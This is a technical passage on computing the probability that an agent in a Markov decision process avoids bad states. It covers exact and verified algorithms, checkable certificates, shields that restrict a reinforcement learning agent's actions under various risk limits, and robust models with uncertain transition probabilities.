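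These bounds do not cover the safety value, which has no discount, and 1/(1 − γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1. We could approximate the safety value with a discount very close to 1, but a run can take exponentially long to end on a model like Haddad and Monmege's chain, so 1 − γ would have to be exponentially small. In 2023, Ye still listed it as an open question whether MDPs have a strongly polynomial algorithm for every discount factor.

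Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs on November 24, 2026. The algorithm answers Ye's question, because a discounted MDP is a linear program of polynomial size for any γ. It also applies to the safety program, which has at most n variables and one inequality for each state-action pair. The graph searches that come before this program use no arithmetic on the probabilities. Together, the searches and the algorithm therefore find the exact safety values in a number of operations polynomial in m, however small p is.

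OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that a path of at most polynomial length always joins any two corners of the region defined by a linear program's inequalities, moving only along the region's edges. Huiberts points out that the textbook simplex method moves along such edges, so it cannot always run in polynomial time. This obstacle does not arise for safety, because corners of the dual program's region correspond to policies, and an agent can get from any policy to any other by changing at most n actions, one at a time. Short paths therefore exist, but a given rule for choosing which action to change next may still lead to a long one.

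The complexity of two related problems was even harder to determine before November. In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities are known only to lie in some set. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, without restrictions on how these sets are described, a strongly polynomial algorithm for robust MDPs with one state and one action would give one for all linear programs. In a game where two players take turns, the equations contain both maxima and minima, so the linear program above does not work. Kalai lists a polynomial-time algorithm for such games among the recent results.

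### Rounding errors and verified software

The guarantees so far assume exact arithmetic, but fast programs use floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. Most decimal fractions, including 0.45, cannot be stored exactly in this format. Each operation may also round its result, which can push a supposed lower bound slightly above the true value.

Programming mistakes are another source of error. Kohlen and colleagues found that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration omits a detail that matters on one of 78 benchmark models. They also report that the program mcsta never finishes on some inputs when computing expected rewards with interval iteration.

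A version of interval iteration designed to rule out both kinds of error has a computer-checked proof that covers everything from the definition of an MDP to low-level code that a compiler can turn into a program. For each probability, the algorithm stores two floating-point numbers, a lower and an upper bound on the exact value. It always rounds down when calculating the lower bound and up when calculating the upper bound, so rounding can widen the interval but never exclude the exact value.

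Kohlen and colleagues built this code into mcsta and tested it on 49 benchmark problems with between one million and 100 million states. It reached the target gap of one in a million on all 49, within a limit of ten minutes per problem. It was about as fast as two unverified versions and used about 20% more memory than one of them. Earlier verified programs for MDPs used exact arithmetic and were much slower.

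The proof shows that the bounds are correct, but not that they will get as close together as the user wants. In floating-point arithmetic, the interval between them might stop shrinking too early, although the user would see this from its width. The proof also doesn't cover some of the surrounding program, including the code that reads the model, converts its probabilities and merges end components. A mistake in that code could make the program compute correct bounds for a different problem from the one the user posed.

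### Answers that another program can check

A different approach is to let any program find the answer and have a second, simpler program check it. For safety, a lower bound is easy to check. The first program lists a number between 0 and 1 for each state, with 0 for the bad states. The second checks that no state's number exceeds the expected number at the next state under the best action. If the check passes, each number is at most the safety value of its state, because the safety value is the greatest solution of the Bellman equation.

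In the example, the list 1, 1, 0.81, 0.81, 0 for states 1 to 5 passes this test. In state 4, for example, action a has value 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.81 = 0.8145, which is more than 0.81. The list therefore proves that the agent can avoid B from state 3 with probability at least 0.81. Checking the list does not require knowing the safe region or how the numbers were found.

An upper bound needs more evidence, because a list of zeros meets the requirement that each number be at least as large as the value of every action, even though states 1 and 2 have value 1. The list must therefore also include a rank for every state with a number below 1. The checker confirms that each bad state has rank 0 and that, in every other ranked state, each action has a possible outcome of lower rank. This proves that the ranked states lie outside the safe region, so every safe state must have a number of at least 1,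 which rules out the list of zeros.

The list 1, 1, 0.82, 0.82, 0, together with ranks 3, 2, 1 and 0 for states 3, 4, 5 and B, proves that Val(3) is at most 0.82. Checking both bounds takes O(m) operations, however many rounds it took to find them. The fixed point certificates of Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues also use ranks this way.

Kohlen and colleagues consider a similar scheme for interval iteration, based on the test from optimistic value iteration. Only the checker would need to be proved correct, so the unverified program could be changed freely. They point out that the checker would have to read the whole model and would need evidence that the end components had been merged correctly, which might limit its speed.

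### A linear program that does not need the safe region

All the methods so far begin by finding the safe region. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear program that doesn't need this step. The paper is mainly about agents that must also reach a target, but the program solves the pure safety problem as well.

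Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step outside Bad and 0 for every step in Bad. Since Bad is absorbing, a run that enters it has a long-run average reward of 0, and any other run has an average of 1. The expected average reward is therefore the probability of avoiding Bad forever. A standard linear program for average rewards has two unknowns for each state, g(s) and h(s). It minimises the sum of all g(s) subject to two inequalities for every state s and action a:

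- g(s) ≥ the sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) · g(s′)
- g(s) + h(s) ≥ c(s) + the sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) · h(s′),

where c(s) is 0 for bad states and 1 for all others. At the optimum, g(s) is the safety value. The numbers h(s) may be negative and have no direct meaning as probabilities.

The second inequality rules out the wrong solutions that we previously excluded by fixing the safe states at 1. In the example, the first inequality forces g(1) and g(2) to be equal. Let g be their common value and let d = h(1) − h(2). The second inequality then requires g ≥ 1 − d in state 1 and g ≥ 1 + 0.5·d for action a in state 2. The bound from state 1 makes g at least 1 when d ≤ 0, and the bound from state 2 does so when d > 0. So g cannot be 0, and the program finds that both states are safe without a graph search. However, it has two unknowns for each state and two inequalities for each action.

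Omidi and colleagues tested the program on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep upright despite random disturbances. The state is the rod's angle and angular velocity, and it is bad if the angle exceeds 0.3 radians or the velocity exceeds 0.6 radians per second in either direction. They divided the state space into a grid of 201 × 201 points and allowed 81 levels of torque, which gives about 3.3 million state-action pairs. They solved the linear program with a commercial solver on a workstation with 32 processor cores.

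The resulting safe region was compared with approximations that use discounting. A discount factor below 1 guarantees that the iteration converges, but it can also change the answer. With discount factors of about 0.99 and 0.98 per 0.1-second time step, the approximate region extended slightly beyond the safe region. With a factor of about 0.97, the error was clearly larger. All these errors were in the dangerous direction, because they classed some states as safe even though every policy starting there has a positive probability of failure. The closest approximation used no discount, so its iteration was not guaranteed to converge.

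The algorithm that counts usable actions finds the safe region exactly, and with less computation than the linear program, because it does no arithmetic on probabilities. But the linear program also gives the values of the states that are neither in the safe region nor certain to fail.

The results are exact, up to the solver's precision, for the grid model but not for the pendulum itself. Omidi and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities from 100 random disturbances for each state-action pair. An outcome with a probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 samples. Missing such an outcome may hardly affect a value of 0.8, but it can make an unsafe state look perfectly safe.

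## Which actions can an agent take without giving up safety?

An agent usually has a task besides avoiding Bad, such as crossing a frozen lake quickly. A single safest policy leaves it no freedom to do that task well, so it is more useful to know, for each state, all the actions that keep the agent as safe as possible.

In the safe region W, an agent can keep its safety by taking exactly those actions whose possible next states all lie in W. Every state in W has at least one such action, and the algorithm that counts usable actions returns W and all of these actions. In the six-state example, W contains states 1 and 2. The agent can take action a in both states. The only excluded action is c in state 2, because it leads to state 3, which is outside W.

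A run that starts in W and uses only these actions never leaves W, so it never enters Bad. This holds however the agent chooses among them, whether it chooses at random, learns as it goes or even tries to cause harm.

The rule also allows every policy that avoids Bad with probability one. A blocked action has a possible outcome outside W, and from there every policy has a positive probability of entering Bad. Any policy with a positive probability of taking a blocked action therefore has a positive probability of entering Bad. So no other safe rule allows more, and an agent that maximises its reward under this rule does as well as any policy that avoids Bad with probability one.

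The rule blocks some actions that usually do no harm. For example, if an agent takes c in state 2 and then acts as safely as possible, it still avoids B with probability 9/11.

### Shields for certain safety

A shield applies such a rule to an agent whose inner workings may be too complicated to verify. Bloem, Könighofer and others proposed shields for reactive systems in 2015. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to agents that learn by trial and error.

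To build this kind of shield, an engineer supplies a safety specification and a coarse model, without probabilities, of what the environment can do. A program combines the two into a game against the environment and computes the states from which the agent can win. As with the safe region, replacing chance with an opponent doesn't change which states these are.

One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres, because up to six litres could flow in before the valve can close again.

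The shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe, so it also works with a finished agent that has no information about the shield. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

When the shield replaces an action during training, the training program can penalise the rejected action or credit it with the reward its replacement earned. Neither method guarantees that the agent stops proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs still converge with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP.

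Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. Each shield for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took at most about two seconds to compute. The unshielded car still crashed at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and left the agent's score about the same. In one grid world, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for those the shield rejected found the best path. These were small demonstrations, and for the grid worlds the shield had a precise model of the environment.

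### The safest actions outside the safe region

From a state outside the safe region, the agent can't avoid all risk, but it can avoid adding to it. Call an action a value-preserving in state s if

Val(s) = the sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) · Val(s′).

By the Bellman equation, every state has at least one value-preserving action. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that a policy attains the highest probability of avoiding Bad if and only if it takes only value-preserving actions.

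A policy that has a positive probability of taking an action that loses value is not optimal, because it could do better by switching to a safest policy instead of taking that action.

The other direction follows from the proof that Val is the greatest solution of the Bellman equation. If a policy takes only value-preserving actions from s, the expected value of the current state stays at Val(s), so the policy avoids Bad with probability Val(s). This holds even if the policy uses memory or randomness.

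In a safe state, the value-preserving actions are exactly those that can lead only to states in W, because an average of numbers no greater than 1 equals 1 only if every number is 1. The theorem therefore extends the earlier rule to every state. In the example, each state has only one value-preserving action (a in states 1, 2, 4 and 5, and b in state 3), so the safest policy is unique.

### Why the rule fails for reaching a target

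The corresponding rule for reaching a target, which allows any action that preserves the highest probability of reaching it, does not work. Suppose the agent wants to reach state 1, and state 4 has an extra action, wait, that stays in state 4. The highest probability of reaching state 1 from state 4 is 9/11. Waiting preserves this probability because the agent is still in state 4 afterwards, but an agent that waits forever never reaches state 1.

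For safety, the same extra action would make state 4 safe, because the agent could wait there forever and avoid B. A run that never enters B has succeeded at safety, but a run that has to reach a target fails if it never gets there, even if its value stays positive.

This affects the program Storm. On the Frozen Lake grid of Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, Storm returned a policy with the highest possible probability of reaching the target, but successful runs took about 345 steps on average because the policy let the robot wander around one part of the grid until a slip carried it out. Another policy with the same probability of success took about 34 steps. On 100 random grids, Storm's policy took at least ten times as long as necessary in 69% of cases.

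*Towards Responsible AI* gives an example in which no shield has the properties of the safe rule. An agent repeatedly picks a or b, and it must pick a at least once. A correct shield must eventually overrule an agent that always picks b, say at step k. It then also overrules an agent that picks b for the first k steps and a afterwards, although that agent would have met the requirement without help. The same problem arises for every choice of k.

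### Earning the most among the safest policies

When several policies are equally safe, we can choose the one that earns the most. Suppose that each action earns a reward and we want the highest long-run average reward on the runs that avoid Bad. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues solve this by constructing a second MDP. It keeps only the states with a positive value and the value-preserving actions, and changes the transition probabilities to

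P′(s, a, s′) = P(s, a, s′) · Val(s′) / Val(s).

These numbers add up to 1 for each action because the action preserves value.

In the example, action a in state 4 leads to state 2, state 3 and B with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The values of states 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 9/11 and 9/11. The new probabilities are 0.45 × 11/9 = 0.55 for state 2, 0.45 for state 3 and 0 for B.

The new probabilities are the old ones conditioned on the run avoiding Bad forever. Along a path from s₀ to sₙ, the factors Val(s′)/Val(s) multiply to Val(sₙ)/Val(s₀), so the path's new probability is its old probability times this ratio. A policy that takes only value-preserving actions avoids Bad from any state s with probability Val(s), so this product is the conditional probability of the path.

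Maximising the average reward in the new MDP therefore gives the highest average reward on surviving runs among all the safest policies. Both steps take polynomial time, and existing programs can do both.

For instance, suppose that state 1 has an extra action d, which stays in state 1 and earns a reward of 2 per step. Suppose also that action c in state 2 earns 100 and every other action earns 1. The new MDP leaves out c because c loses value, however much it earns. An agent that starts in state 3 should take b there and a in states 4 and 2 until it reaches state 1, and then take d forever. Its average reward on surviving runs is 2.

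This method puts safety ahead of every other goal. In state 3, it blocks action a, which avoids B with probability 0.8, because action b avoids B with probability 9/11, or about 0.818. An engineer might accept the slightly lower probability in exchange for a simpler route or a higher reward.

### Allowing some risk

Suppose we accept any policy whose probability of entering Bad from the starting state is at most λ. We write risk(s) for 1 − Val(s), the lowest probability of entering Bad from s.

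A δ-shield, which Jansen, Könighofer and others described in 2020, compares the risk after an action with the lowest risk available. It allows the action in state s if

δ · (the expected risk after the action) ≤ risk(s),

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the expected risk may be at most twice the minimum. In the example, δ = 0.9 allows action a in state 3, since 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 is less than 2/11.

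In a safe state, this shield blocks every risky action for any positive δ, because any multiple of zero is zero. An additive version allows the risk to rise by up to a fixed amount. With an allowance of 0.2, it lets the agent take action c in state 2, which raises the risk from 0 to about 0.182, and action a in state 3, which raises it to 0.2. An agent that keeps going round the loop 1, 2, 3 therefore passes the test at every step but enters B with probability one.

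Small risks can add up to an unacceptable total even without a loop. Heck and colleagues use a model in which the agent makes two decisions in a row. Each time, it can choose a careful action, which moves on without risk, or a risky one, which enters Bad with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves on. A final step then enters Bad with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does.

Two careful actions give a total risk of 0.1, one careful and one risky action give 0.19, and two risky actions give 0.271. If the risk limit λ is 0.2, the agent can take one risky action but not two. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both, because each one raises the expected risk only from 0.1 to 0.19. Whether a risky second action is acceptable depends on whether the first was risky, so a shield that uses only the current state either allows two risky actions or blocks an acceptable policy.

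A δ-shield can even allow an action that exceeds the risk limit on its own. Suppose the safest action in the starting state has a risk of 0.2 and another has a risk of 0.3. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows both, but only the safest action meets a limit of 0.2.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

When λ = 0, the rule for the safe region keeps every agent safe and does not restrict any acceptable policy. Heck and colleagues prove that for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model on which no shield can do both.

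In an example with λ = 0.5, the states are a start, a left state, a right state, a safe end and a bad end. From the start, the run moves to the left or right state with probability 0.5 each. In either of these states, the agent can take a careful action, which leads to the safe end, or a risky action, which leads to the bad end.

| Action on the left | Action on the right | Probability of the bad end | Acceptable? |
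|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0 | yes |
| risky | careful | 0.5 | yes |
| careful | risky | 0.5 | yes |
| risky | risky | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield never interferes with an acceptable policy. If the run goes left and the agent proposes the risky action, the shield must allow it, because the agent may be one that would have been careful on the right. For the same reason, the shield must allow the risky action on the right. It therefore allows an agent to take the risky action on both sides, and that agent reaches the bad end with probability one.

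The same proof works for other limits λ if we change the probabilities of the first step. Let x be the smaller of λ/2 and (1 − λ)/2. From the start, the run goes left with probability x, right with probability x, straight to the bad end with probability λ − x, and otherwise to the safe end. A policy that is risky on only one side fails with probability exactly λ, and one that is risky on both sides fails with probability λ + x.

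The limit λ on the probability of failure applies to all possible runs together, but the shield observes only one of them. It cannot determine what the agent would have done if chance had gone the other way. More memory does not help, because the agent never made that decision. A program that could read the agent's whole policy in advance would avoid this problem by computing the probability of failure before the run starts. The problem also doesn't arise when λ = 0, because one possible run that fails is enough to make a policy unacceptable.

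### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield must therefore assume something about how the agent acts in the runs that the shield does not observe. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible in all of these runs, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes that it acts as dangerously as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk. At each step, it adds

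(the probability of the history so far) × (the expected risk after the agent's choice − the risk of the current state).

If the agent acts as safely as possible everywhere else, its probability of failure is risk(start) plus this total. The shield therefore allows a choice as long as the total stays at or below λ − risk(start). Otherwise, it allows only value-preserving actions.

The pessimistic shield uses the highest probability of entering Bad instead of the lowest. It adds up how much the agent's choices have reduced this worst-case probability, again weighted by the probability of the history. The shield allows only value-preserving actions until the total reaches the worst-case probability at the start minus λ. After that, it can allow any choice, because the overall risk would stay within the limit even if the agent acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere.

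The model with two decisions has a lowest risk of 0.1 and a highest risk of 0.271. With λ = 0.2, the optimistic shield can allow 0.1 of extra risk, and the pessimistic shield requires a reduction of 0.071.

| First action | Second action | Total risk | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0.1 | allows both | allows both |
| careful | risky | 0.19 | allows both | allows both |
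| risky | careful | 0.19 | allows both | blocks the first action |
| risky | risky | 0.271 | blocks the second action | blocks the first action |

A careful first action reduces the worst-case probability of reaching a bad state from 0.271 to 0.19, so the pessimistic shield then allows the risky action. A risky first action adds 0.09 to the optimistic shield's total, and a second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, which would bring the total above the allowance.

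The optimistic shield never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it doesn't keep every agent within the limit. In the five-state model with λ = 0.5, the risky action on either side adds 0.5 to the probability of failure. The optimistic shield allows it on both sides, so an agent that takes it on both fails with probability one. The pessimistic shield keeps every agent within the limit, but in this model it blocks the risky action on both sides, even though allowing it on one would be acceptable.

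In the six-state example, suppose an agent starts in state 2 with λ = 0.5 and keeps looping through state 3. The optimistic shield allows three laps, which give a risk of 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. It then blocks c, since a fourth lap would add at least 0.512 × 2/11, or about 0.093. The agent then stays between states 1 and 2, so the shield enforces the limit in this case.

The pessimistic shield never allows c. In the example, the highest probability of entering B is 1 from every state, so no action reduces the worst case. The same problem arises in any model where an agent can always return to danger later.

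### Saturated shields

Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, fall between these two approaches. They keep every agent within the limit and can't allow any further policy without breaking it. In the five-state model with λ = 0.5, one saturated shield allows the risky action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. If the shield has access to the agent's action probabilities, it can also allow the risky action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, for any p between 0 and 1. The overall risk is then at most 0.5·p + 0.5·(1 − p) = 0.5.

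None of these shields is best for every agent, since each allows policies that the others block. A saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit that some policy can meet, but the general proof uses the axiom of choice and does not show how to construct one.

Heck and colleagues therefore build shields step by step from records of the actions an agent chooses. The construction starts with a shield that allows only value-preserving actions. For each recorded history, it then computes the highest risk of any policy that the shield would allow if it also allowed the agent's choice there. If that risk is within the limit, the construction adds the choice to the shield.

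In the five-state model, the first risky action in the records uses the whole allowance, so the construction rejects the other. An early choice of little use can therefore prevent a more useful one later. For every recorded choice, the finished shield makes the same decision as some saturated shield.

An offline shield uses records collected in advance. An online shield starts with no records and adds the agent's choices after each episode, so it blocks a new risky choice the first time and can allow it from the next episode on.

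Updating the shield in the middle of an episode would break the guarantee. In the five-state model, whether the agent went left or right, the update would immediately allow the risky action on that side. Each updated shield would be safe by itself, but the agent would reach the bad end with probability one.

### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on four models with 15 to about 87,000 states. One model is a corridor, a slippery 5 × 3 grid with a pit. In another, a power management system must serve requests before its battery runs out. In the two delivery models, a drone must avoid other drones, on a 13 × 8 grid in one and a 21 × 15 grid in the other. They tested each model with a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to be more careful, and an agent that chose actions at random. With three limits per model, this gave 36 combinations.

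Every shield used the exact transition probabilities, unlike those in work such as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In all four models, some policy could avoid Bad with probability one, so the classical shield allowed no risk. The table gives selected results, with the probability of failure followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Model, agent and limit | No shield: failure | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
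|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, random, 0.1 | 0.733 | 0 / 0.116 | 0 / 0.116 | 0.098 / 0.153 | 0.100 / 0.148 |
| Power, greedy, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 / 0.771 | 0.479 / 1 | 0.047 / 0.839 | 0.050 / 0.848 |
| Small drone grid, greedy, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 / 0.207 | 0.240 / 1 | 0.160 / 0.538 | 0.200 / 0.656 |
| Small drone grid, random, 0.2 | 0.962 | 0 / 0.722 | 0.052 / 0.839 | 0 / 0.722 | 0 / 0.722 |
| Large drone grid, greedy, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 / 0.160 | 0.139 / 0.915 | 0.197 / 0.733 | 0.200 / 0.743 |

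The additive δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. It often behaved either like the classical shield or as if there were no shield, as with the greedy agent in the power management model. The original δ-shield, which multiplies the risk, allowed no risky action in any of the models. The optimistic shield exceeded the limit in about half of the combinations, and it hardly reduced the probability of failure for the random agent in the corridor. The pessimistic shield stayed within the limit but allowed almost exactly the same actions as the classical one.

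The online and offline shields stayed within the limit in every combination and usually allowed more than the other safe shields. For the greedy agent on the large drone grid, the online shield allowed 0.733 of the actions instead of 0.160, but for the random agent in the corridor it allowed only 0.153 instead of 0.116. On the small drone grid, it allowed the random agent no more than the classical shield did. The random agent probably gained less because the online and offline shields learn about particular histories, which it seldom repeats.

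In four cases with a limit of 0.2, the additive δ-shield was clearly more permissive than the online and offline shields and still stayed within the limit. But its design doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold, so an engineer would have to check each agent separately.

Heck and colleagues also tested a memoryless version of the offline shield, which decides from the current state alone. It learns faster because each decision applies to every history that ends in that state. For the random agent in the power management model with a limit of 0.2, it allowed 100% of actions, while the version with memory allowed 84.1%. For the greedy agent in the corridor with a limit of 0.1, it allowed 2.0%, while the version with memory allowed 20.2%.

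Speed was not a serious obstacle. With the greedy agent and a limit of 0.2, the classical shield handled between 2,200 and 2,900 decisions per second on one processor core, including simulation time, and the online shield handled between 700 and 1,800. Longer episodes slowed the online shield, from 2,200 decisions per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes on the small drone grid. In most cases, the offline shield was close to its final share of allowed actions after about 40,000 recorded steps. That share measures how rarely the shield interferes, not how well the agent does its task.

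## What if the transition probabilities are uncertain or learned from data?

The calculations so far assume exact transition probabilities. In practice, the probabilities usually come from experiments, simulators or logs, and are only approximate.

The safe region depends only on the supports of the transition distributions, so it is still exactly correct even if every probability is wrong, as long as every support is correct.

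The values outside the region do change. In the six-state example, suppose action a in state 4 leads to B with probability 0.12 instead of 0.1, and back to state 3 with probability 0.43 instead of 0.45. Going through state 4 is then worth 0.45/0.57 ≈ 0.789, less than the 0.8 from the direct action in state 3. The best action in state 3 therefore changes from b to a, although Val(3) falls only from 0.818 to 0.8.

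Listing too many outcomes is also harmless to safety, but omitting a possible one is much more dangerous. If a model includes every outcome that can happen, and perhaps some that cannot, every invariant set in the model is also invariant in reality. The computed region may be too small, but an agent that stays in it avoids Bad with probability one.

### One missing transition

Suppose that action a in state 1 leads to state 3 with probability 0.001 and to state 2 otherwise, but the model contains only the move to state 2. States 1 and 2 are safe in the model, but the true safe region is empty, because the only action in state 1 can lead to state 3, and state 2 is safe only if state 1 is. The true value of states 1 to 4 is therefore zero, instead of one for states 1 and 2 and 9/11 for states 3 and 4.

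These zeros apply to runs that never end. Over a limited time, the agent is still fairly safe. It visits state 1 about 333 times in 1,000 steps. Each visit leads to state 3 with probability 0.001, and from there the run enters B with probability 2/11 before it returns to state 2. The risk over 1,000 steps is therefore roughly 333 × 0.001 × 2/11, or 6%. Computing it step by step gives the following figures.

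| Steps from state 1 | Lowest probability of entering B |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 45% |
| 100,000 | 99.8% |
| No limit | 100% |

### What samples can guarantee

An engineer who tries action a in state 1 a thousand times never sees the move to state 3 with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. More samples make this mistake less likely, but they can't rule out rarer outcomes. For any number of samples N, an outcome with probability 1/(100N) goes unseen with probability at least 0.99. If every action might have such an outcome leading to B, every safety value might be zero. So samples alone can't prove that an agent has a positive probability of avoiding Bad forever.

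Samples can support a guarantee for a limited time. If we fix a region in advance, try an action N times, and stay in the region every time, then with 95% confidence the probability that this action leaves the region is at most about 3/N. If this bound holds for every action the agent uses, the agent leaves the region within H steps with probability at most 3H/N. Keeping that probability below 1% takes about 300·H samples of each action.

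A guarantee without a time limit needs an additional assumption. The simplest is that the supports are known, for example from the program code or the physics of the system. Finding the safe region then requires no samples, and data only help to estimate the values outside it.

Another option is to assume a lower bound on all positive probabilities. In the example, there are 54 combinations of a state, an action and a possible next state. If no positive probability is below 0.001, about 7,000 samples of each action are enough to observe every possible outcome with 95% confidence. But the data cannot confirm the bound. If one outcome has probability 0.0001, 7,000 samples miss it about half the time.

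*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the same kind of bound with a more demanding test. It computes a confidence interval for the probability of each outcome, then adds up the lower ends for the outcomes that have occurred. If the sum exceeds one minus the assumed bound, the remaining probability is too small for another outcome. In the example, this takes about 7,700 samples for an action with one outcome and about 11 million for a fair coin toss. The coin toss takes more because uncertainty about how often each side comes up lowers the sum, even though it has nothing to do with whether a third outcome exists.

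Some methods learn the probability of safety without building a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) first treats unvisited states as unsafe, then gradually enlarges the set of states from which the agent's risk is within a chosen limit. To learn about the edge of this set, the agent explores with the riskiest policy that still meets the limit. The method stays within the limit throughout learning only if its estimates are exact, and it assumes that every run ends.

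### Planning for the worst distribution

A robust MDP replaces each action's single distribution with a set of distributions. After the agent picks an action, an opponent called nature picks a distribution from that action's set, and the next state is drawn from that distribution. The robust safety value is the highest probability of avoiding Bad that the agent can guarantee whatever nature picks.

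The controllable predecessor now has to hold for all the distributions:

CPre(X) = the states in which some action has its support inside X under every distribution in its set.

For each action, we can collect all the next states that have positive probability under at least one distribution in its set. The definition then reduces to the ordinary one, with this collection as the action's support. Once these supports are available, the algorithm that counts usable actions finds the robust safe region in linear time. To find the supports, we check for each action and possible next state whether some distribution in the action's set gives that state positive probability. If each check takes polynomial time, so does the whole computation. When linear inequalities describe the sets, we can do each check with a linear program.

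Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, use the complementary operation, which collects the states where, whatever action the agent takes, nature can choose transition probabilities that give a positive probability of entering a given set. They prove that repeating this operation finds exactly the states from which nature can give every agent policy a positive probability of reaching that set. This takes O(n²) tests of a state against a set.

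They also point out a problem with a common approach, which lets nature pick any distribution within some distance of an estimate. However small the distance, nature can move a little probability to any state, including a bad one, so the safe region is empty and every infinite-horizon value is zero. The usual remedy is to forbid nature from adding outcomes to the estimated support. This makes the problem meaningful again, but it assumes that the estimated support includes every possible outcome.

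With fixed supports, uncertainty lowers the values gradually. In the example, suppose that each probability strictly between 0 and 1 may be off by up to 0.02. States 1 and 2 remain safe. For action a in state 4, the worst case raises the probability of B from 0.1 to 0.12 and lowers that of state 2 from 0.45 to 0.43. Going through state 4 is then worth 0.43/0.55, or about 0.782, while the direct action in state 3 is worth 0.78. Action b is therefore still the best in state 3, by about 0.002, and the robust value of that state is about 0.782 instead of 0.818.

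Asadi and colleagues give an algorithm for the harder problem of reaching a target with probability one, which needs on the order of n³ tests. They ran it on slippery grids and standard benchmark models with up to about 10,000 states and a 60-second limit. Of the 288 instances to which an earlier method also applies, their algorithm solved 283 and the earlier method solved 81. The earlier method turns the model into a game in which nature picks a corner of each set, and the number of corners can be exponential.

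### Computing the robust values

If we fix the agent's policy, only nature still has a choice, and a linear program of polynomial size computes the exact probability of safety. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, obtain it from expected counts, like those in the dual program for ordinary MDPs. Let x(s) be the expected number of visits to state s, and f(s, s′) the expected number of moves from s to s′. Nature's distribution in s is then f(s, ·)/x(s). If the allowed distributions p are those with A·p ≤ b, this ratio has to satisfy the same inequalities. Multiplying by x(s) gives

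A·f(s, ·) ≤ x(s)·b,

which is linear in the unknowns.

When the agent can choose too, policy iteration computes the robust values of the current policy with the linear program, switches to better actions and repeats. It returns exact values and needs only polynomial memory, but the proven bound on the number of rounds is exponential. It was tested on goals such as reaching a target, with a time limit of 120 seconds. Where actions had many outcomes, it solved models about ten times as large as a game-based method could, with up to about 1,200 states in an inventory problem. On slippery grids, where actions had at most three outcomes, the game-based method was about ten times faster.

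No one has shown that exact robust values can be computed in polynomial time. The problem is at least as hard as solving turn-based stochastic games. The recent polynomial-time algorithm for these games does not settle the robust problem, because translating a robust MDP into a game can produce an exponentially larger game. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that policy iteration runs in strongly polynomial time for rewards with a fixed discount factor when each probability may vary by a fixed amount around its estimate. This result does not cover the safety value, which has no discount.

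### Shields for uncertain models

A shield that relies on estimated transition probabilities can allow more risk than intended. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead builds a robust MDP from confidence intervals and keeps the probability of failure within a limit for every transition distribution those intervals allow.

The shield tracks how much risk the agent may still take. Along with each action, the agent must choose a risk allowance for every possible next state. Each allowance must be at least an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from that state. The expected allowance must also not exceed the current one under any transition probabilities the model allows.

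This also avoids the conflict between safety and permissiveness that Heck and colleagues found. In their five-state model with a limit of 0.5, the agent now has to divide its allowance before the run goes left or right. It can give 1 to the left state and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but the two cannot total more than 1. The shield therefore no longer relies on an assumption about what the agent would have done on the other side.

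The paper proves that every policy the shield allows meets the limit. It also proves that if the limit is somewhat above the lowest achievable risk, the agent loses little reward compared with the best safe policy, and loses less as the model becomes more accurate. For a model learned from data, the safety guarantee holds with the same confidence as the intervals. This requires either the correct supports or a correct lower bound on the positive probabilities. Without either, the intervals allow a small chance of failure at every step, so the method usually finds no shield for an infinite run, but it doesn't give a false guarantee.

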